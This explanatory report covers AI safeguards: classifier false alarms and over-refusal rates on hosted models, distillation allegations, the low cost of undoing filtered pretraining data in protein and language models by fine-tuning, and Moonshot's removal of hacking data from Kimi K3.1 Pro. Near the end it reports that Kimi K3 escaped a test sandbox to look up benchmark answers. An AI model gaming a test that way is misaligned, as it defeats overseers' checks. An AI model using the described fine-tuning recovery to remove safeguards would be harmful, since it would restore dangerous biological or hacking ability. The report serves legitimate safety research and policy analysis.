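False alarms are a constant problem. Understanding AI found that, the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

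A good classifier can still irritate users because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly stops 99 and wrongly stops 9,999, so only about 1% of the requests it stops are harmful. If the developer reduces false alarms by 85% without missing more attacks, that share rises only to about 6%.

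Agents make this worse because they send many requests in a row. If a harmless request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the classifier, and the chances are independent, a job of 200 requests has a probability of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

of at least one interruption. A limit that hardly touches someone who asks occasional questions can therefore disrupt nearly a fifth of another customer's long jobs.

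Because the developer controls the servers, customers also depend on it for access. In June, businesses that had built on Fable lost it for nearly three weeks, even if they had nothing to do with hacking. The retention rule caused problems for firms with confidential data. Anthropic acknowledged complaints about retention, price and safeguards when it introduced Fable 5.1, and worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the safety records in the customer's own cloud. The analyst firm Constellation Research, in *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance*, advises buyers to look beyond a model's benchmark scores and ask who gets its full capability, and when.

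### What customers did next

Most customers could accept the fallback. More than 95% of sessions never triggered it, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful than a refusal. Latitude made a similar compromise in 2021, when it passed AI Dungeon's blocked requests to its own models. The SWE-bench result suggests that customers had almost nothing to gain by avoiding the fallback for ordinary programming.

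Specialists could apply for access to a less restricted model. Anthropic now has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that offer vetted users looser limits in their own field while other safeguards stay in place. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic also sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest repairs, so customers can benefit from the stronger model without being able to give it arbitrary instructions.

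Neither verification programme is for AI research. A laboratory whose work Fable blocked could accept Opus or look for another model, but it could not use these programmes to show that its purposes were safe.

Customers could also choose an Opus model from the start. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards also trigger less often than Fable 5.1's, so a deployer who wanted fewer interruptions did not necessarily have to leave Anthropic.

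Open-weight models were much cheaper for those prepared to leave. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with Fable's $50. The coding company Cursor had used a Kimi model to help build its own agent, and DoorDash used Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. Both American companies were willing to use Chinese models, but these models were older than K3, and price is enough to explain their use. The report does not connect either company's choice with blocked requests.

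People defending computer systems have a clearer reason to want a model without a server-side block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models while fending off a hacking attempt by OpenAI models. Even this example does not show that a hosted model had refused to help.

The evidence of anger at Fable's limits is therefore much stronger than the evidence of lost customers. Lambert wrote that the hidden safeguard had motivated his peers to build open alternatives, but he was describing the intentions of people who already favoured open models. Businesses can also switch without anyone noticing. Fable's refusals come with a category, so a company's software can send only the refused requests to another supplier and keep using Anthropic for the rest. The cost of switching (S in the earlier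 comparison) then applies only to a small part of the work. Research on combining a capped model with an uncapped one has found that the two can sometimes complete harmful tasks that neither completes alone.

### Distillation and Kimi K3

A competitor can also try to copy a hosted model's behavior through distillation. The competitor sends many prompts to the hosted model, called the teacher, records its answers, and trains another model, called the student, to give similar answers to similar prompts. The student can gain much of the teacher's capability without the competitor seeing the teacher's weights.

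Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defends this legitimate use as vital to open innovation. The US government objects to secret, large-scale copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection while extracting American models' abilities.

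Anthropic had already accused Moonshot by name in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company, on subjects including coding, data analysis and tool use. Anthropic could find the pattern on its own servers, but by its count millions of exchanges had already taken place.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of possible sanctions on models built from stolen technology (Quartz, 2026). The next day, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to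 build Kimi K3* reports.

In response, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. These claims are compatible if the ministry meant that companies everywhere distil models they are entitled to use.

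The public could use Fable for only about 18 days before K3's release, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Fine-tuning on collected answers can be quick, so the accusation could be true, but Fable is unlikely to have influenced more than the last stage of K3's training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer, and copying from them could have mattered more.

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may have limited the hacking ability of Moonshot's K3. British and American government testers found K3 far behind leading US models at writing exploits, despite its strong general scores. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, the data would have contained little advanced hacking because the classifiers blocked it. The testers had switched off the US models' server-side safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that an ordinary customer could not easily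 have copied.

This explanation assumes that the distillation happened, and an ordinary lag would produce much the same result. Chinese models have trailed American ones in cybersecurity since at least early 2025, well before Fable existed, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did worse than K3. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, also had no classifier that blocked cybersecurity requests, although its answers would have been less expert than Fable's. Research biology could test the explanation, because Fable's classifiers blocked it very broadly. If missing answers explain K3's weakness at exploits, K3 should be unexpectedly weak in research biology too.

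If The Decoder is right, a block on Anthropic's servers also restricted what a copied model could learn. The benefit might not last, because K3 has open weights and others can retrain it.

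## Biology: protein models trained without viral data

Anthropic can block biology requests to Fable because it runs the servers. Developers of specialised biological models usually publish the weights, so a lasting limit has to be built into the model itself. The makers of two prominent models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left data on viruses out of training. Filtering the training data is in principle the most thorough kind of limit, but in October 2026 researchers reported that they had undone its effect in a comparable protein model for less than $80 of computing.

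### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings with some letters hidden, and learns to predict the hidden letters from the rest. Evolution has eliminated most chains that don't work, so a model that predicts the letters well has learned something about which changes a protein can undergo and still work. Evo 2, a genome model, learns in a similar way from DNA, by predicting each letter from the ones before it.

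Biologists can use these predictions to judge a mutation before making it in the laboratory. A common score is

s = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original),

where each p is the probability the model gives to an amino acid at that position. A very negative score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. To check the scores, researchers rank many mutations by s and compare the order with the results of experiments. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

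*Evo 2*, a retrospective by Arc Institute, which led the model's development, mentions using the model to identify mutations that cause disease. It also describes working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) that scientists designed with the model's help. Such phages might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

Laboratories that study human viruses want similar help. A model that predicted which mutations a virus can tolerate could help them choose vaccine targets that the virus cannot easily change and identify variants likely to escape existing antibodies. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that limiting these models may hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic. But someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want many of the same predictions.

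The Evo 2 team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. It did not want its open model to spread the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black and colleagues). The company EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the training data of ESM3-open, along with sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

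### Early tests on Evo 2

In 2025, two groups of safety researchers tried to restore what Evo 2 lacked, both using the version with 7 billion parameters. Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on genomes of viruses that infect humans and measured its perplexity, where lower values mean better sequence prediction. On viruses absent from its training data, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, but with only 12 test genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

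The researchers also tested whether the model could predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original Evo 2 did no better than chance, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8. A virologist who needed only this prediction would do better to use EVEscape than to fine-tune Evo 2, although a single fine-tuned genome model might serve many other purposes.

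*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 raised the average correlation between its predictions and experiments on human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164. The fine-tuning took 28.9 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors, about $116 at $4 an hour. The improvement in predicting sequences carried over quickly to closely related viruses but poorly or not at all to more distant ones. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal activity contained some relevant information before fine-tuning, so the filter had not kept everything out. They called the final correlation modest and did not think it amounted to a real-world threat.

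Neither group could tell how much of the lost ability it had restored, because nobody had trained an Evo 2 that included the viruses. If A is a model's score, the recovered share is

(A fine-tuned − A filtered) / (A unfiltered − A filtered).

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, a gain of 0.130. How much of the loss from filtering this restored depends on what an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored, which is unknown. If it would have scored 0.20, fine-tuning restored 78% of the loss, but if it would have scored 0.40, only 36%. Wei and colleagues did compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered protein model, but that model also differed in its design and training, so its score cannot be used as the score of an unfiltered Evo 2.

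### The same models with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made this comparison for ESM-2, a widely used family of open protein models. They trained models of the same design from scratch, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%. Models of the same size otherwise had the same training, so the difference between their scores measures the filter's effect.

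Removing all viral proteins from the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins. Performance hardly changed on 186 sets for other proteins. The unfiltered model's correlation was only about 0.26 on one group of viral tests, so the filter removed nearly half of a modest ability.

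The effect grew with model size. The loss was 0.068 at 650 million parameters and was not statistically significant in smaller models. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it, about 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. The filter thus mainly prevented an improvement that larger models would otherwise have made.

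Maiwald and colleagues also measured how well the models filled in hidden amino acids, using the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the right answer at each of n hidden positions. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised L on viral proteins by 0.161. Since e^(−0.161) ≈ 0.85, the model typically gave the right answer about 15% less probability. On other proteins the change was under 1%. The narrowest filter raised the viral loss by 0.102, nearly two-thirds as much, while removing about one forty-second as many entries. A developer can therefore get much of the effect from a small exclusion, though the advantage of the broad filter grew with model size.

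The third test was predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when the chain folds. At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model's precision was 2.8 percentage points lower on viral proteins and 0.6 points higher on others.

The filter reduced performance much more on some virus families than on others. Six of the 31 sets of viral experiments concerned a single family, on which the largest model lost 0.342 on average. That family accounts for more than half of the total loss, and the average loss on the other 25 sets is only about 0.07. The unfiltered model had predicted this family's sequences best, so there was more ability for the filter to remove. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference. A filter with a good average result may therefore not protect against a particular virus.

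### What it cost to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute needed for recovery on each task, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), and its cost in dollars. The dollar figures use the researchers' assumptions that an H100 performs about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour in practice and costs $4 an hour to rent.

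| Model size | Filling in viral proteins | Predicting viral mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or less | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs (under $0.15) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1–1.50) | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

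The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Recovery was complete on average, though not in every experiment. The restored 3-billion-parameter model also behaved almost exactly like the unfiltered one when the researchers trained both further on laboratory results.

Recovering the viral capability slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on those proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which would probably matter little to a laboratory interested in viruses, while the loss on the groups of viral proteins used for the comparison fell by 0.36 to 0.44.

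A laboratory could unintentionally weaken the filter's effect through ordinary fine-tuning. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and remained 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had some effect.

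The rising cost offers some hope for larger models, but it is hard to project. The cost of restoring the first task rose 9- to 16-fold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but only 3- to 6-fold over the next, similar increase in size. For a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested, extending the slower growth gives a cost in the thousands of dollars, while the faster growth gives tens or hundreds of thousands.

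The study has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model once, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. They also trained for less time than the original ESM-2 developers, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so filtering might hurt a fully trained model more. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than several rival designs. None of the three tests measures the ability to cause harm, and ranking mutations more accurately is far from producing a working virus.

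### Filtering in language models

Language-model developers also filter training data, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's developers did to limit its knowledge of hacking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on dangerous biology. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, a safer substitute for testing weapons knowledge directly. The stronger of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about dangerous biology than the unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated subjects.

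O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a forbidden subject. Researchers had typically been able to undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the forbidden knowledge afterward. A company adapting a model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but probably not filtering.

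That result contrasts with Maiwald and colleagues' partial recovery from non-viral data. A plausible explanation is that proteins in all organisms follow the same physical rules, so a model can learn something about viral proteins from non-viral ones. An encyclopedia article about a battle, by contrast, contains no information about virology for a model to learn.

Filtering is much weaker when someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, though a person who can find that passage may not need the model to repeat it. Circuit breaking hindered the models' use of supplied text, which supports combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists search tools as a threat for which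 no tamper-resistant defence exists. It adds that human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also make poorer use of what it finds, but that nobody had tested this directly in large models.

Filtering also seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing behaviour. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without any precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact may appear in only a small part of the training data.

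### Data and skill

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 at current prices, and that undoing the safeguard costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that the need for computing power was a weak barrier. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the harder part. The research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, even though these covered a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Someone seeking the dangerous knowledge itself would have to find experts who could collect and check the data. The researchers acknowledge, though, that nobody knows how good the data must be for fine-tuning to work.

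Protein models lack this protection because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate. The cost of the enhancement (E in the earlier comparison) is mostly skilled labour for a protein model, and mostly data and skilled labour for a language model.

Fine-tuning is also starting to take less time and expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a research post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a trial from March 2026. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat the fine-tuning of Evo 2 in a weekend, for about $760. The original work had taken an expert several weeks. Median perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, though this was not statistically significant.

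The comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because other scientists had published code for fine-tuning Evo 2 in the meantime and Lukosiute already had experience with AI. The $760 is about ten times Maiwald and colleagues' highest figure, but Evo 2 is a larger model, and real projects have to spend money on false starts. Righetti and colleagues judged the present risk to be low because other public models already performed better than the fine-tuned Evo 2.

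Training AlphaFold 2, the model that transformed protein structure prediction, cost an estimated $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it was trained on cost around $12 billion and took decades to assemble. If dangerous biological abilities depend on new data of this kind, controlling that data could work where filtering fails.

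When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model mostly lost ability on those families and did not regain it from the others. Restricting new data on a few dangerous families might therefore limit models without harming work on the rest. Righetti and colleagues recommend such restrictions, along with checks on who may use powerful biological models. Neither measure can withdraw sequences and model weights that are already public.

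Evo 2's developers could have foreseen most of this, and they have publicly acknowledged that fine-tuning can recover some of the filtered ability. They also tested the model for safety before releasing its weights. According to Righetti and colleagues, over 100 researchers had endorsed this practice for biological models, but developers had followed it for fewer than 2.5% of releases. ESM3 was also among the few tested.

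### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't make it harder for the model to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make later learning harder. They trained language models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They first removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, at regular intervals during training, they adjusted each model to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Ordinary training between these adjustments may have helped limit the damage to other subjects.

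To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, the smallest suppressed model needed fine-tuning on about three times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone. The largest needed 20 times as much, 2.09 million tokens compared with 0.10 million. At that size, a model treated with a common method of removing knowledge after training needed only about 1.5 times as much. Suppression barely affected the prediction of general text, but it made answers about biology, a neighbouring subject, somewhat worse than filtering alone did.

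The absolute cost was still tiny. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so undoing the suppression in the largest model took about

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶

operations, or 0.013 exaFLOPs. At Maiwald and colleagues' prices, this costs about four cents. Filtering alone would cost a fraction of a cent to undo.

Differences in testing help explain why these amounts are so far from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical papers well, and a model can pick up much of the papers' vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models knew the facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models, the suppressed ones still did worse on medical questions than those with filtering alone. Their token counts may therefore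 understate how much fine-tuning it takes to restore factual knowledge.

Medicine is also a much broader subject than weapons biology, and 1 billion parameters is small for a language model. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and did not try every way of modifying it. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but that trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes they tested for the cost to matter to a determined user.

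*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly examines whether a developer can prepare a model so that it does not learn a chosen capability from new data but stays useful for everything else.

### Locking the weights

A different approach is to obstruct fine-tuning on any subject. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock for language models that replaces some of a model's internal blocks with deeper ones. Anyone can still run and inspect the model, but training it further takes more memory and computation and is less stable. The lock is designed to hold even if an attacker knows how it works.

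A lock that hinders fine-tuning on any subject would impede useful research with a genome model. It would have obstructed the scientists who fine-tuned Evo 2 to design bacteriophages as much as someone working on human viruses. It would also do little to stop users from reading information from a model's internal activity without fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues did. The lock might not work on Evo 2 at all, because the model's internal design differs from that of most language models.

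Any such defence can raise an attacker's costs only so far, because nobody will pay more to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out. The post adds that the real limit may be much lower, since someone with a narrow purpose can skip most of the training data. For biological models, the limit is already low. By the same rule of thumb as before, training Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or roughly $19,000 of computing. Even perfect tamper resistance could not raise the cost of the missing ability above that amount for someone with the data and skill to train a replacement. Undoing the filter took less than 0.5% of the original computation, far below the European Union's threshold for treating a modifier as a developer.

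### Why missing information is not a guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether removing information can ever ensure slow recovery. Suppose a developer knows I, the amount of information about a subject that remains in a model, and wants to promise that recovery will take at least B(I) steps of fine-tuning. Models can contain the same information and behave identically, yet learn at different speeds, because their weights represent the same behaviour in different ways. The promise must hold for all of them, so

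B(I) ≤ min T(v),

where T(v) is the recovery time of version v and the minimum covers every version with the same information. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model with no information about the target at all that recovers in a single step. Knowing only that I is zero, a developer can promise nothing more than that.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that kept its behaviour the same and required no extra training. After brief fine-tuning, the altered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once such changes are taken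 into account.

On questions held back from fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 45.3% in its original form and 54.0% after it was altered, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary unfiltered model. The alteration therefore closed only about 60% of the gap on new questions. The match on training questions may partly reflect memorisation. With only three runs of each model, the remaining difference is uncertain. The fine-tuning was also much shorter than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

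The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiment, but it rules out only a guarantee based on information alone. Filtering may still slow recovery in most real models, and a developer might be able to prove a limit by also controlling how the model learns. Until someone proves such a limit, developers can report how long a filtered model withstood the attacks they tried, but they cannot promise that a better attack will take as long.

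## Kimi K3.1 Pro: an open-weight release with hacking data removed

In October 2026 Moonshot AI used data filtering to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as the largest protein model Maiwald and colleagues tested. Moonshot made it by training its July model, Kimi K3, much further.

### What Kimi K3 could do

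The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 together and reported the results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model starts from a known flaw and tries to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The test tracks progress through several milestones, ending with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

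| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open-weight model, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the network.

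The testers concluded from K3's single complete attack that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026, only months before K3. K3 completed none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real targets.

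K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in the government tests.

### What Moonshot removed

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model differs from K3 mainly in having much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and is adjusted to score better. The tasks came from hundreds of fields. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as training went on. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between a model's general training and its final tuning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

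Maier describes the skill as a by-product of broad coding data, although someone at Moonshot must have chosen to include security tasks.

K3.1 Pro was built from K3, which already contained a good deal of hacking knowledge, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. Leaving security data out of the later training stages could keep K3.1 Pro from learning more about hacking, but it did nothing to remove the knowledge inherited from K3.

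Moonshot used an internal test to measure the effect of the removal. The test covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained with the hacking data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), gives the same two figures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

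### How much the removal achieved

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But it prevented only a small part of the improvement since K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.17.

About five-sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed what it considered the sources of hacking skill. Either the filter missed a lot of security material, or most of the improvement came from general training in coding and tool use. The second explanation seems more likely, because writing an exploit, like ordinary debugging, requires reading unfamiliar code, running it, and working out why it failed. If so, a developer cannot filter out most of the hacking skill without making the model worse at programming.

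Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. The four published scores match 7 tasks out of 21 for K3, 17 for the released model, 18 for DeepSeek's and 19 for the unfiltered version, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered version, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. The rise from 7 to 17 is very unlikely to be luck.

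The score of 81.0% is also hard to compare with other results. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of ExploitBench's 41, so Moonshot's tasks must be considerably easier, or its hints and repeated attempts must help a great deal. Maier calls 81.0% a high absolute figure for a model that anyone can download, which is true of this test, but K3.1 Pro would probably achieve code execution on well below 81% of ExploitBench's tasks.

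The three attempts matter as well. Suppose that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent. The released model's chance of success on one attempt, p, then satisfies

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81,

so p is about 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the unfiltered version. With five attempts, the released model would solve 1 − 0.57⁵, or about 94%, of the tasks, which is more than the unfiltered version solved with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller. Still, someone could make up for much of the cut by paying for more computation, without changing the model.

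### Moonshot's case for releasing it

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it. It does not claim to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that such capabilities should spread gradually. It also argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

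The security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader version of the argument about defenders in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), before K3.1 Pro existed. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. But he also says that attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing the safety training and fine-tuning for attack. This is a problem for Moonshot because its comparison covers only the model as released, and a modified K3.1 Pro could be closer to the frontier.

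The comparison with closed models is also weak because the versions on sale have server-side safeguards that limit public access to their full hacking ability. An attacker who cannot get exploits from a stronger American model may gain a lot from a weaker one without those safeguards. Moonshot's principle would be more convincing if it compared K3.1 Pro with what the public can get closed models to do.

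The principle also sets no upper limit. The level Moonshot allows itself to release rises whenever closed models improve, so in practice the rule delays releases. A three-month delay is close to the gap in general ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model. Moonshot may therefore have promised little more than it would have done anyway.

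Whether three months is long enough depends on how fast defenders can repair their software. In October 2026, critical flaws were disclosed in a wave that became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The disclosures came before K3.1 Pro's weights were available, so they are not evidence against this release, but they suggest that many defenders were already behind when it arrived.

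Moonshot's best defence is that attackers had an alternative in DeepSeek's open model, which by Moonshot's count was slightly better at exploiting flaws than the filtered K3.1 Pro. By the same count, the unfiltered version would have been better than both, so removing the hacking data may have kept Moonshot from releasing the strongest open-weight model on this test. But the test had only 21 tasks, so the order of the three could be chance, and nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison.

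Moonshot had other reasons to show restraint. The week before, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. Constantin notes that the company was also under pressure from Washington, and that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's stated principle could still be sincere, but these pressures make it harder to predict whether the company would keep to it if they eased.

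### Who would want the skill back

Removing the hacking data has had little or no measured downside for most buyers of a coding model, who have no use for exploits. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro solved 67% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 13% for K3. Moonshot also charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3.

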